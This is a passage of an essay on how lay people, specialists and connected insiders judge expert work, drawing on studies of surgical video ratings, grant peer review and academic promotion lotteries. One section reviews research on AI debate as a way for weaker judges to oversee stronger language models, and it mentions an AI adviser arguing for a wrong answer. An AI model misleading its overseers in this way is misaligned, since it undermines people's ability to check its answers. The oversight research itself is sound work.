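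Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016), in *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, found no significant link between surgeons' rated skill in gastric bypass and patients' later weight loss. Surgeons can apparently judge a colleague's manual skill from a video. Their ratings predict early complications in operations where the handwork is difficult, but are a much weaker guide to whether the patient will benefit.

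### Lay people who watch surgeons

Expert surgeons have little time to watch videos, so several research groups have tried paying people online with no medical training to watch them instead. In *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier tests mostly used fairly simple tasks, often on practice models. They chose a much harder task, the keyhole removal of a cancerous gullet, which took about three and a half hours per video.

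Ketel and colleagues cut eight surgical recordings into 64 clips of up to ten minutes. Two specialists and about 31 lay raters scored each clip for depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency and handling of tissue. The lay raters had first watched a training video and taken a short test in which they compared a good surgeon with a poor one. They completed 1,984 ratings in under two days. The specialists took three and a half months, but they also rated the full-length recordings.

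The two groups gave the same average score, 14.34 out of 20, but they did not give the high scores to the same clips. The intraclass correlation between their scores was 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and Ketel and colleagues wanted at least 0.7. The 95% confidence interval reached only 0.50, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. For tissue handling, the correlation was slightly below zero. Agreement on whole operations was somewhat better, at 0.42, but with only eight operations that estimate is very imprecise.

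The lay raters' average scores for each clip ranged from 12.8 to 15.6, while the specialists' ranged from 7.5 to 19.5. Some of the specialists' wider range must be noise, since each of their averages came from only two people. But their scores correlated at 0.76 with a more detailed assessment of the full recordings, compared with 0.19 for the lay raters. This comparison favors the specialists, because the same two people made both assessments of each operation. Blood loss is a fairer check, and it also correlated more closely with the specialists' scores than with the lay raters', though again over only eight operations.

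Specialists' ratings are imperfect too. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, the ratings of the two surgeons who set the standard had a reliability of only 0.61, and one surgeon tended to mark several points lower than the other, so a lay rater who disagreed with their average might occasionally have been right.

### Where lay and specialist judgements agree

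Surgery is an awkward test of outsiders' judgment because so little of it is familiar to them. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013) compared lay and specialist ratings of more everyday things. In one experiment, professional writers and students rated 205 short stories for creativity. In another, 15 engineers and 274 psychology students rated five mousetrap designs from pictures, judging overall creativity, how well each would work, and several other qualities. The table also includes the surgical clips and an earlier poetry study that Kaufman and colleagues describe. The comparison is rough because the surgical figure is an intraclass correlation and the others are ordinary correlations.

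| What people rated | Lay raters | Agreement with specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a mousetrap would do its job | 274 students | 0.79 |
| Creativity of short stories | 106 students | 0.72 |
| Overall creativity of a mousetrap | 274 students | 0.29 |
| Creativity of poems | More than 100 students | 0.22 |
| Skill in removing a gullet | About 31 online raters per clip | 0.18 |

The mousetrap study by Kaufman and colleagues is the most instructive case, because students and engineers rated the same pictures, and how closely they agreed depended on what they had to judge. Nearly everyone knows what a mousetrap is for and can imagine a mouse in it. But when students and engineers judged whether a design opened up new ways of thinking about the problem, the correlation between their ratings was around zero. The study used only five mousetraps, and nobody tested them, so the engineers may have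 been wrong about which ones worked.

The students' judgments of poetry failed in a different way. Their combined ratings were highly consistent, with a reliability of 0.94, but had almost no relation to the judgments of the poets and critics. The students shared a taste, so adding more students would only have measured that taste more precisely.

A little training sometimes brings outsiders' ratings close to those of experts. For the short stories, ratings by 41 people with some relevant background, such as English teachers and students who did research on creativity, had a correlation of 0.89 with the professional writers' ratings, against 0.72 for the 106 students without such a background. Training didn't have this effect in engineering, where first-year students' ratings of the mousetraps' overall creativity had a correlation of 0.96 with the psychology students' ratings and 0.52 with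 the engineers'.

People outside a field seem to be able to judge its research findings moderately well. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology plain descriptions of 27 published findings and asked them to guess which ones other researchers had reproduced. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% of the time when they were also told how strong the original statistical evidence was. Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled the results of prediction markets, in which researchers bet on replications, and found that the markets were right about 73% of 103 findings. The two studies covered different sets of findings, so the gap between lay people and researchers is uncertain, but it doesn't look large.

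Many findings in social psychology are claims about how ordinary people behave. Everyone has some experience of that, so lay people have some sense of which claims are surprising, and surprising claims are more likely to be false. Lay people would presumably be much worse at judging findings in protein chemistry, where they have no idea what would be surprising.

### Debate before a lay judge

Lay evaluators might recognise a fault they couldn't find themselves if someone else pointed it out. One way to arrange this is a debate, in which two informed sides argue for different answers and a judge who knows less picks one. AI researchers have tested debate with language models as the debaters, because people may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do.

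The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024). Language models debated questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, against 60% without any help. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see whether a quotation was genuine, so they always had some evidence that was exoteric in Goldman's terms.

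Debate doesn't always help the judge. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), people who saw arguments and counter-arguments did about as well as people who saw none. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker models as judges. They did better with a debate than alone when the debaters had a text the judges lacked. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the debaters had more ability but no extra information.

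A more recent experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), came closer to Levy's hard cases. People judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after talking to one. That counts against Levy's expectation that skilled advocates will cancel each other out or mislead. But a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer faces no opposition, so this is a fairly weak comparison.

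Debate suits questions about a text because a judge can settle them by checking a quotation. In a dispute over surgery on the oesophagus, both sides could point to the same ten seconds of video, and the judge would still need to know what a clean dissection looks like.

### Checklists and faking

A checklist can transfer some of a specialist's knowledge to a lay evaluator, as long as each item describes something the evaluator can see. Ketel and colleagues gave lay raters a form that covered general qualities such as efficiency. The specialists also had a longer form, which divided the operation into eight phases and asked about the quality of the result in each. Ketel and colleagues thought it wasn't feasible to give lay people this form. A rater who can't recognise a lymph node can't judge whether the surgeon has removed the right ones, even if a checklist includes that item.

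Examples may teach novices to judge work when descriptions don't. Kaufman and colleagues mention an experiment in which novices looked at drawings alongside experts' scores. When the novices then rated new drawings, they generally agreed with the experts. Everything that mattered was visible in the drawings, so the novices only had to learn what to look for.

Specialists can learn to display features that anyone can see. Anyone with a clock can measure operating time, and in gastric bypass the slower surgeons had more complications. But if hospitals began to reward speed, surgeons could hurry, and the sleeve operations show that faster surgery doesn't necessarily mean better results for patients. Specialists can also learn to give smooth answers in a courtroom. A quotation from a story is much harder for a debater to fake, because the debater doesn't control the text.

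The surgeons in Michigan chose which video to send. They belonged to an improvement programme and had been asked for a representative operation, so most probably sent one. If their licences had depended on the video, they would have had a strong reason to send their best. Paterson had a similar incentive when Lee came to watch him operate. An evaluator can remove the surgeon's choice of video by picking recordings at random from a full year's operations, as long as somebody else controls the camera.

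## Specialist knowledge against preference for one's own field

Experienced surgeons notice things in a recording that lay raters miss. But they have also spent decades in one branch of surgery, and people tend to think well of the work they chose. A panel of such surgeons might be too kind to their own branch, or too hard on it because they know its faults. Here, an insider works in the same field as the person being judged, and an outsider has more general training and doesn't work in that field. Insiders may favour people they know, but they can also favour their field without having met anyone else in it.

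Most of the evidence comes from research funding. Funding agencies keep their reviewers' scores, and other scientists' reactions to the research can be counted years later.

### How many outsiders are worth one insider

Suppose that several evaluators score a piece of work out of 100 and someone averages the scores. Each score equals the work's true quality, plus a bias b that all evaluators of that kind share, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. For a panel of n evaluators:

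expected squared error = b² + σ² ÷ n

Adding panel members reduces only the noise term. Because errors are squared, one error of 10 points counts as much as four errors of 5 points.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off between noise and bias. An insider has a noise of 8 points and marks the field 6 points too high, while an outsider has a noise of 15 points and no bias.

| Evaluators on the panel | Insiders (36 + 64 ÷ n) | Outsiders (225 ÷ n) |
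|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 225 |
| 2 | 68 | 112.5 |
| 3 | 57.3 | 75 |
| 4 | 52 | 56.3 |
| 5 | 48.8 | 45 |
| 10 | 42.4 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 39.2 | 11.3 |

One insider is much more accurate than one outsider, but a panel of five or more outsiders is more accurate than a panel of the same number of insiders. The insiders' mean squared error can't fall below 36, the square of their 6-point bias, however many of them sit on the panel. Insiders do better as long as the number of evaluators is smaller than the difference between the two noise variances divided by the squared bias, which here is (225 − 64) ÷ 36, or about 4.5. Halving the bias to 3 points would raise this limit to almost 18, so insiders with only a small preference for their own field do worse than outsiders only on large panels.

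All this assumes that the outsiders' errors are independent, which is doubtful. People who can't follow the technical argument may all be impressed by the same confident summary or the same famous university. The students who rated poems had this problem, because they shared a taste. If the errors of any two outsiders have a correlation of ρ, the outsiders' expected squared error becomes:

225 × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

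With a correlation of 0.1, the number of outsiders needed to beat an equal number of insiders rises from five to eleven. Above 0.16, no number of outsiders is enough. Letting evaluators see each other's scores raises the correlation. When 247 academics at American medical schools reviewed research proposals and then saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers, they changed their own scores 47% of the time. Anyone who wants the benefit of averaging should collect the scores before the discussion.

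When all the applicants work in the insiders' field, insiders' generosity raises every score equally and doesn't change the ranking. Only random error can then put the wrong person first, and insiders make less of it, so they choose better than outsiders at every panel size. Their bias does harm when the panel compares applicants from different fields or applies a fixed standard.

### Medical researchers who judge their own area

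The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has to make this kind of comparison between fields. It relies on committees of working scientists to score applications. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li linked nearly 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them and concluded that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

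Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, models how a reviewer can be both better informed about their own area and biased towards it. A committee wants to fund a project only if its quality exceeds U, the value the money could produce elsewhere. A reviewer gets an imperfect signal of that quality, which is more precise for projects in the reviewer's own area. But the reviewer also gets a private benefit, B, when a project in that area wins funding, and so recommends such a project whenever its expected quality exceeds U − B.

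The committee knows about the bias but can still be right to follow the advice. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, U is 60, and the reviewer sees the quality exactly. With a bias of 10, the reviewer recommends everything above 50. Recommended projects have an average quality of 75, so the committee is right to fund them, even though it would reject those between 50 and 60 if it could identify them. With a bias of more than 40, recommended projects average less than 60, so the committee ignores the reviewer and funds nothing in that area.

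Knowledge and bias should affect decisions differently. If reviewers only know more about their own area, having an insider on the committee helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones, whereas if reviewers only favour their area, it helps both equally.

Li counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. A simple comparison of related and unrelated applicants would have misled, because scientists tend to cite good work. Applications from people no committee member had cited later earned about 6 citations on average, compared with 10 or 11 for applications from people one member had cited.

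Li addressed this problem by using the structure of the committees. Each had 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who served for four years, and 10 to 20 temporary ones. Both kinds had similar scientific records, but the permanent members had more influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. For example, a permanent member might have cited one applicant and a temporary member another. The two groups of applicants appeared similar in quality, so a difference in their success should mostly reflect the influence of the reviewers who had cited them.

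Measuring the quality of rejected applications was harder, since they produced no funded research. But the NIH expects so much preliminary work for these grants that applicants often publish the research anyway. Li searched for articles that the applicant had published within about a year of the meeting and that shared at least four significant words with the application's title, then counted their later citations. For an application called "Genetics of Invasion and Egress in Toxoplasma", the method found an article about how that parasite leaves its host cell but missed two others that the grant had supported. The measure is crude, but funding did not noticeably affect it, so it allows a reasonably fair comparison between funded and rejected applications.

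Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by about half a percentage point, against an overall success rate of about 21%. The gain was nearly two points among the best quarter of applications, with no clear change among the worst quarter. One would expect this pattern if reviewers both knew their own area better and favoured it. Closer scrutiny should have hurt weak applications, but the reviewers' preference for their own area seems to have offset this. When Li excluded renewals, weak applications did appear to lose 0.8 points, though the evidence for that is thin.

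Li describes the benefits of reviewers' expertise as only "weakly" outweighing the costs of their bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives Li's estimate that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. This small advantage is a good reason not to ban insiders from these committees, but it doesn't justify trusting them without question.

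### Citations come from insiders too

A sceptic can object that Li judges insiders by whether other insiders later cite the work they recommend. If everyone who studies a particular parasite overrates a certain kind of experiment, a reviewer from that field will recommend it and the field will later cite it. The reviewer will look well informed despite having only predicted what colleagues would favour.

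Li's comparison removes part of this problem. Both groups of applicants worked in a committee member's area, so heavy citation within a field should inflate the figures for both. But the comparison can't show whether citations track anything valuable, because reviewers who share their field's taste will be good at predicting its citations even if that taste is bad.

Patents are a useful check on reviewers' judgment, because companies and inventors have less reason to care about academic fashion. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents a 2015 study by Li and Leila Agha of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with worse scores led to fewer citations and fewer patents that built on the research. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 14% fewer such patents. The committees could evidently judge, to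 some extent, which research would be useful outside their own circle. But Li and Agha assessed committees as a whole, so the result doesn't show that this knowledge came from the members closest to each project.

Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) come closer to testing this in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*. They found that close experts' scores predicted both academic citations and attention outside universities, such as press coverage and citations in policy documents. Public attention is also an imperfect measure of value, since scientists can promote their own work to journalists. Still, the objection looks weaker when insiders also predict outcomes that their colleagues don't control. Answering it fully would require data on the treatments that eventually reach patients, which can take decades.

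### Reviewers who are harsher on their own field

Other researchers have found the opposite bias. An American medical school let Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues redesign a real competition for ideas about diseases of the hormone system, which they describe in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). The competition attracted 150 proposals of about six pages each. The 12 best would win $2,500 each, and the winning ideas would shape a second round with $1 million in grants.

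The school recruited 142 of its own researchers as evaluators. About a third had published on these diseases, another third had only co-written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no connection to the subject. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals, applicants didn't know who was judging them, and the evaluators had no contact with one another.

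A trained librarian assigned standard medical keywords to each proposal. Boudreau and colleagues compared these with the keywords on each evaluator's publications to measure how close the evaluator's work was to the proposal. The closest evaluators scored proposals about 1.1 points lower than the most distant evaluators did. This gap is large because scores had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points after allowing for differences between proposals and between evaluators. If only the closest evaluators' scores had counted, the average proposal would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking.

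Random assignment makes it unlikely that insiders gave lower scores because they received worse proposals. Boudreau and colleagues think that insiders notice more problems. A non-specialist can see why a cure for diabetes would be valuable but may not know that the proposed method failed in a similar trial. Insiders would then find more extra reasons to mark a proposal down than to mark it up. Rivalry is another possible explanation, and hiding names doesn't rule it out, because a reviewer can recognise a competing idea without knowing whose it is. However, Boudreau and colleagues argue that the detailed pattern of scores doesn't fit self-interest.

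The study had no independent measure of the proposals' quality, so the insiders' low scores might have been accurate, and the outsiders may have been too generous to ideas whose flaws they couldn't see. Either way, a proposal's chances depended partly on how many insiders happened to review it.

The most original proposals also received lower scores, although a little originality helped. The penalty was about as large as the one for closeness. Boudreau and colleagues measured originality by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in some 21 million earlier articles. The evidence for a bias is weaker here, because nobody can assign originality at random and unusual ideas may be more likely to fail. If there is a bias, a larger panel won't fix it as long as its members work from the same established ideas. The effects could last, because scientists abandon between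 a third and a half of rejected proposals.

NIH reviewers favoured their own area, while reviewers at the medical school gave theirs lower scores. Differences between the settings could explain this. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss applications in a meeting, where a permanent member can argue for an application they favour. They also decide how much money goes to their area. The medical school's evaluators worked alone on anonymous proposals, all about one group of diseases, so they could find faults but had no way to argue for a particular applicant. Whether insiders favour their own area therefore seems to depend on how the evaluation is run.

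### How much reviewers disagree

Noise contributes to error as well as bias, and among grant reviewers it is very large. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH process with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real applications for cancer research. Two scores for the same application were on average no closer than two scores for different applications. The reviewers' written comments on strengths and weaknesses did not agree either.

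All 25 applications had eventually won funding, nine of them only after revision. Reviewers who can easily tell a good proposal from a hopeless one may still disagree about which of two good ones is better, so the result doesn't show that NIH reviewers can't recognise quality at all. But the NIH rejects about four in five applicants, and many of its hardest decisions are between good proposals.

The medical school competition gives a better idea of agreement across a full range of proposals. Differences between proposals explained 26% of the variation in scores, or roughly 20% after correcting for chance. A single evaluator's score therefore had a reliability of about 0.2. The average of three evaluators' scores would have a reliability of about 0.43, and the average of fourteen, roughly the number each proposal received, about 0.78.

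The NIH assigns each application to at most three reviewers before the meeting, and the committee rejects between a third and a half of applications without discussion, based on those reviewers' scores. With so few scores, noise is likely to matter more than a modest preference for one's own field. This favours insiders as reviewers, provided their scores are less noisy than outsiders' scores. The best evidence on whether they are comes from how the projects turn out.

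### Which specialists predict best

Franzoni and colleagues had such evidence from 5,769 applications made between 2012 and 2018 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of medical research. The foundation's reviewers score applications separately before they meet, so each score can be linked to a person. Franzoni and colleagues used a language model to compare the text of each application with the reviewer's own publications, and counted the reviewers in the closest quarter of matches as experts. For example, the publications of a specialist in hormones and metabolism were very close to a proposal on treating obese patients with early signs of diabetes, and very distant from one on the brain.

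The researchers then followed the funded projects for at least five years. When an expert put a project one fifth lower in the ranking, it later received 63% fewer citations and 44% less public attention. Other reviewers' scores did not predict later success. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over the decision, but their scores were no more predictive.

The experts were accurate when they gave a project a poor score but made large errors when they gave a very good one. They also scored applications slightly more generously than other reviewers did, as one would expect from Li's results. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that experts may exaggerate the importance of their field or deliberately promote its projects, but did not test either explanation. The pattern did not seem to come from a preference for risky, original projects, which was another possible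 explanation.

These results are less secure than those from the medical school. The foundation chose reviewers partly for their expertise, so experts may have received projects that were easier to judge. Franzoni and colleagues could also follow only the projects that won funding. They tried to correct for this statistically, using the number of applications each reviewer had to score that month, on the assumption that a heavy workload makes decisions noisier but is unrelated to the projects' quality. An experiment in the AEA RCT Registry, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, avoids the first problem by assigning proposals to reviewers at random. It was due to run from December 2025 to January 2026, with reviewers' prediction errors as the outcome.

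Italy has already randomised the choice of evaluators, though to assess academics rather than projects. Academics there need a national qualification before a public university can promote them, and a lottery among eligible professors fills the five seats on each field's committee. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, used this lottery to compare committees that happened to get stronger or weaker researchers, using about 60,000 applications from the first national round.

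Stronger researchers were stricter. Replacing an average committee member with one whose publication record was one standard deviation better lowered a candidate's chance of qualifying by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of 37%. Stronger committees also ranked candidates better, so their strictness was not simply a bias. Makany and Zinovyeva found that the candidates these committees approved received more citations afterwards, while those they rejected received fewer. If the committees had only raised the bar, they would have rejected some fairly good candidates, and the rejected group would have done better in later years.

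Famous publications, by contrast, didn't help the Danish foundation's reviewers. The most likely explanation for the difference is that all the Italian evaluators already belonged to the candidates' discipline. A strong record seems to help someone who knows the subject, but it is a poor substitute for that knowledge. Citations are also the main measure in the Italian study, so the sceptic's objection applies there too, especially since the stronger researchers gave more weight to the impact of candidates' publications.

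Evaluating others takes good insiders away from their own work. Members of the Italian committees had to assess hundreds of candidates over two years, and their research output fell by a total of about 20% of a normal year's publications. They also supervised fewer doctoral students afterwards. The strongest researchers lost the most output and became especially reluctant to volunteer again, so an organisation that wants the best specialists for every decision may soon run out of them. However, one strong member can improve the rest of the panel. Professors whom the lottery placed with more accomplished colleagues wrote longer reports and became stricter.

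### When the knowledge is worth the bias

Specialist knowledge is worth the bias when the panel is small, as it is in most grant reviews, the work is hard for outsiders to understand, and the candidates come from the same field. The case for outsiders is strongest when an organisation can get many independent opinions and has to divide money between fields, or decide whether a field deserves any, since insiders will rarely conclude that their own field should close.

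Organisations can also combine insiders and outsiders on one panel. In the example with invented scores, a panel of two insiders and three outsiders has an expected squared error of 37.9, compared with 48.8 for five insiders and 45 for five outsiders, because the outsiders dilute the bias and the insiders reduce the noise. This again requires the panellists' errors to be independent, and in a real meeting the outsiders may defer to the specialists. The panel would then have the insiders' bias without much benefit from its size.

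The lopsided errors at the Danish foundation suggest a simpler precaution. An organisation can usually believe a specialist who says that a project in their field won't work, but someone from a neighbouring field should take another look at any project the specialist calls outstanding. Hiding applicants' names doesn't stop reviewers from favouring their own field, since they can still see which field a proposal belongs to.

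Insiders on a committee can slightly improve its decisions now but weaken the applications it receives later. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li points out that scientists who expect a committee to be biased against their field may put less work into their research and applications, and some may never enter the field. Li's estimate of the benefit from insiders covers only submitted applications, so it leaves out these losses. An agency that keeps insiders on its committees for their knowledge should therefore check from time to time who has stopped applying.

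People from neighbouring specialisms may often be the best compromise, because they know much of what specialists know but are less attached to the field. The oncologists who challenged Paterson, for example, could recognise an incomplete mastectomy but had no surgical technique of their own to defend.

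## Personal ties between evaluator and evaluated

In a small specialism, the people best able to judge a candidate have often taught the candidate or written papers with them. They may know things that a CV doesn't reveal, such as which co-author had the idea for a joint paper, and this knowledge makes their evaluation more accurate. But they may also favour the candidate out of friendship, which makes it less accurate.

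Evaluators may promote more of the candidates they know because they can judge them more accurately, so a higher success rate among those candidates doesn't prove favouritism. Suppose all the candidates have identical CVs, their true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an honest committee promotes anyone whose expected quality is above 80. The committee rejects every stranger, because each has an expected quality of 50. It knows how good its acquaintances are, so it promotes the 20% who are above 80. A corrupt committee that knew nothing extra about its acquaintances, but promoted 20% of them anyway, would produce the same success rates.

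Well-connected candidates may also be better, since people who publish a lot tend to have more co-authors. A fair test therefore needs candidates who have a friend on the committee by chance.

### Committees chosen by lottery

Spain chose its academic promotion committees by lottery from 2002 to 2006. Its public universities had previously chosen their own professors, and in the 1990s they gave 93% of permanent posts to internal candidates. The government wanted promotion to depend more on merit, so it introduced national exams. Officials filled the seven seats on each committee by drawing from a drum that held one ball for every eligible professor in the discipline.

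Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, used the random draw of committee members to measure how ties to evaluators affected candidates' chances of promotion. Two candidates might each have a former adviser in the pool, but only one of those advisers might be drawn for the committee. For each candidate, Zinovyeva and Bagues compared the number of acquaintances on the committee with the number expected from the draw. The difference was due to chance, so it was unrelated to how good the candidate was.

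The 2012 working paper by Zinovyeva and Bagues covers about 30,000 candidacies in 967 exams, with roughly ten candidates for each post. About 11% succeeded. Having a doctoral adviser or co-author on the committee raised a candidate's chances by 9 percentage points (a 78% increase). A colleague from the same university raised them by 4 points (35%), and a weak tie, such as a professor who had sat on the candidate's thesis committee, raised them by 2 points (19%). Sharing only a co-author or adviser with an evaluator had no detectable effect.

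These are large effects for one vote in seven. A candidate who was one standard deviation above average in each of publications, citations, doctoral students and thesis committees gained about 7 points, so having an adviser or co-author on the committee helped at least as much.

Choosing eminent evaluators didn't reduce favouritism. Stronger researchers on Italian committees were stricter judges, but in Spain stronger researchers favoured their acquaintances about as much as weaker ones did.

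Zinovyeva and Bagues looked at successful candidates' research over the next five years to find out whether the committees had been well informed or had shown favoritism. Successful candidates with an adviser, co-author or colleague on the committee had weaker research records than other successful candidates, both before and after the exam. If these evaluators had spotted hidden research promise, it should have shown up later. Successful candidates with a weak tie on the committee later did better than the others. This effect was only marginally significant overall, but it was clear among new associate professors, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

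An adviser may know that a candidate teaches well or helps their colleagues, which a publication record doesn't show. Zinovyeva and Bagues accept this possibility but doubt that it explains such a large advantage, because eligible evaluators in a survey of 1,294 rated publications in indexed journals as the most important factor in promotion. Advisers may also sincerely overrate the kind of research they do themselves, which would still be unfair to the other candidates, even though it favours a field more than a friend.

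Personal ties can help evaluators find good work. Zinovyeva and Bagues cite studies of leading economics journals in which editors used their connections with colleagues to find papers that later had a high impact. An editor who publishes friends' weak papers damages the journal, whereas a Spanish evaluator who promoted a weak friend faced few consequences. Evaluators probably make better use of what they know about their friends when the result affects them too.

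### Telling information from favours

Waiting for later research takes years and shows only whether favours or information had the larger effect. Bramoullé and Huremović (2026), in *Promotion through Connections*, developed a way to estimate both effects from data available on the day of the decision.

The method relies on the fact that well-informed decisions look more random to an observer who lacks the information. In the example of the honest committee, an observer who has only the CVs can predict that the committee will reject every stranger, but can't predict which acquaintances will pass, since their CVs are identical too. A favour, by contrast, lowers the bar equally for all acquaintances and doesn't make their results any harder to predict.

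In the simpler version of their model, the chances of promotion are:

without a tie: Λ(φ)

with a tie: Λ((φ + B) ÷ σ)

Here φ is the grade that the candidate's visible record earns, and Λ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns a grade into a probability. B is the bonus from favours. σ measures how much more widely the committee's opinions vary among candidates it knows than among strangers with similar records, and it equals 1 if ties bring no information.

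For associate professorships in Spain, Bramoullé and Huremović estimated B at about 0.50 and σ at about 1.20. With those values, a tie would change three candidates' chances as follows.

| Chance without a tie | With favours only | With information only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 94% | 86% | 90% |

Favours from an evaluator they know help candidates whatever their record. What the evaluator knows about them helps candidates with weak records, who would probably have failed anyway and may benefit from good news. It hurts candidates with strong records, because they have little to gain from good news and a lot to lose from bad. Bramoullé and Huremović could therefore separate the two effects by measuring how the advantage of a tie differed between candidates with weak and strong records.

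They applied the method to the Spanish exams and to the first round of the Italian national qualification, using data from the project that Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2015) describe in *Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?* The table gives the average gain from having at least one tie to the committee. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Post | Chance without a tie | Gain from a tie | Part due to favours | Part due to information |
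|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associate professor, Spain | 9.2% | 7.5 points | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Full professor, Spain | 7.4% | 5.1 points | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| Associate professor, Italy | 42.0% | 4.4 points | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Full professor, Italy | 40.8% | 4.3 points | 4.1 | 0.2 |

Personal ties to evaluators raised candidates' chances in Spain by 82% for associate professorships and 69% for full professorships, compared with about 10% for both posts in Italy. Bramoullé and Huremović found evidence of favouritism in all four groups, but found evidence that evaluators had better information about candidates they knew only for associate professorships. That makes sense, because evaluators can learn little from a young researcher's short CV, while a candidate for a full professorship has a long public record.

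The small Italian figure for information combines two larger effects that nearly cancel out. Among candidates for associate professorships, information added 2.2 points for those with less than an even chance of success and took away 1.9 points for those with better chances. The 2.2-point gain is half the average gain of 4.4 points from a tie across all candidates for these posts. When Bramoullé and Huremović dropped one of their statistical assumptions, the 2.2 points fell to 1.4 and the average effect of favours rose from 3.8 points to 5.0. The simpler model may therefore overstate the role of information in the Italian committees' decisions.

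The method can also confuse favouritism with information. If evaluators help some friends a great deal and others not at all, their decisions look random and the model counts some of the favouritism as information. If a cautious committee prefers a candidate it knows to an equally promising stranger because the stranger is a bigger risk, the model counts that caution as favouritism. Bramoullé and Huremović acknowledge both problems.

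### Where the two studies agree

Both studies used the same Spanish exams, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of two different countries. But they used different evidence from those exams, and both found that favours outweighed information when the tie was strong. Bramoullé and Huremović also checked their results against the professors' later publications. New full professors with a tie to their committee published less over the next five years than others whose records had earned the same grade. The gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation for full professors and less than a tenth for associate professors.

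The two studies disagree somewhat about weak ties. For associate professorships, Bramoullé and Huremović found that a weak tie brought roughly as much information as a strong one and no detectable favour, which fits the earlier study. However, few junior candidates had weak ties, and the estimates are imprecise. For full professorships, a weak tie brought no detectable information and about a third as much favour as a strong tie. Bramoullé and Huremović take this as a sign that Spanish academics were trading favours well beyond their close friends. The case for evaluators with weak ties is therefore fairly good for junior posts but doubtful for senior ones.

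### Hiding the name

An evaluator can favour a friend only if they know who the candidate is. *Nobel and Novice* (Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested how much an author's name matters by inviting more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper. That paper was by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, who was little known and early in his career. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name.

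Only 23% of reviewers recommended rejection when they saw Smith's name, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw Inoua's. The paper was the same, so its quality can't explain the 42-percentage-point gap between Smith and Inoua.

The experiment tested fame rather than friendship, so it is only indirect evidence about personal ties. It also doesn't show which reviewers were right. A reviewer who can't check every step of an argument might reasonably trust an experienced economist more than a beginner. But a reviewer who has the whole paper shouldn't need the name very much, and a 42-point gap looks far too large to be a sensible allowance for experience.

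Hiding names works best when the evaluator can see everything that matters in the work itself. The surgeons in Michigan rated videos without knowing who was operating, and the medical school's evaluators scored anonymous research proposals. A promotion committee can't do this, because it is judging a career, and a list of publications identifies its author. Hiding the name also prevents evaluators from using what they know about someone personally, which matters little for a finished paper but more for a young researcher whose best work is still to come.

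### Which ties to exclude

The Spanish and Italian results support barring advisers, co-authors and close colleagues from voting. For junior posts, this loses some information, but an adviser can still write a reference. The committee knows who wrote the praise and can discount it, and the adviser has no vote to trade.

Organisations can't rely on evaluators to declare their own ties. Spanish law required evaluators to withdraw if they had a close personal connection with a candidate, such as kinship or a well-known friendship. Zinovyeva and Bagues found that the lottery assigned 832 professors to judge their own former doctoral students and only 22 withdrew. This rate, under 3%, was much the same as among evaluators generally. An organisation would do better to check for ties itself, since thesis records, author lists and staff directories reveal most of the strong ones.

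Excluding evaluators who have personal ties to a candidate is hardest in small specialisms, where it is also most needed. Candidates in the smaller half of Spanish disciplines could expect 56% more of their own advisers and co-authors on their committee than candidates in the larger half, and each of these ties helped them more.

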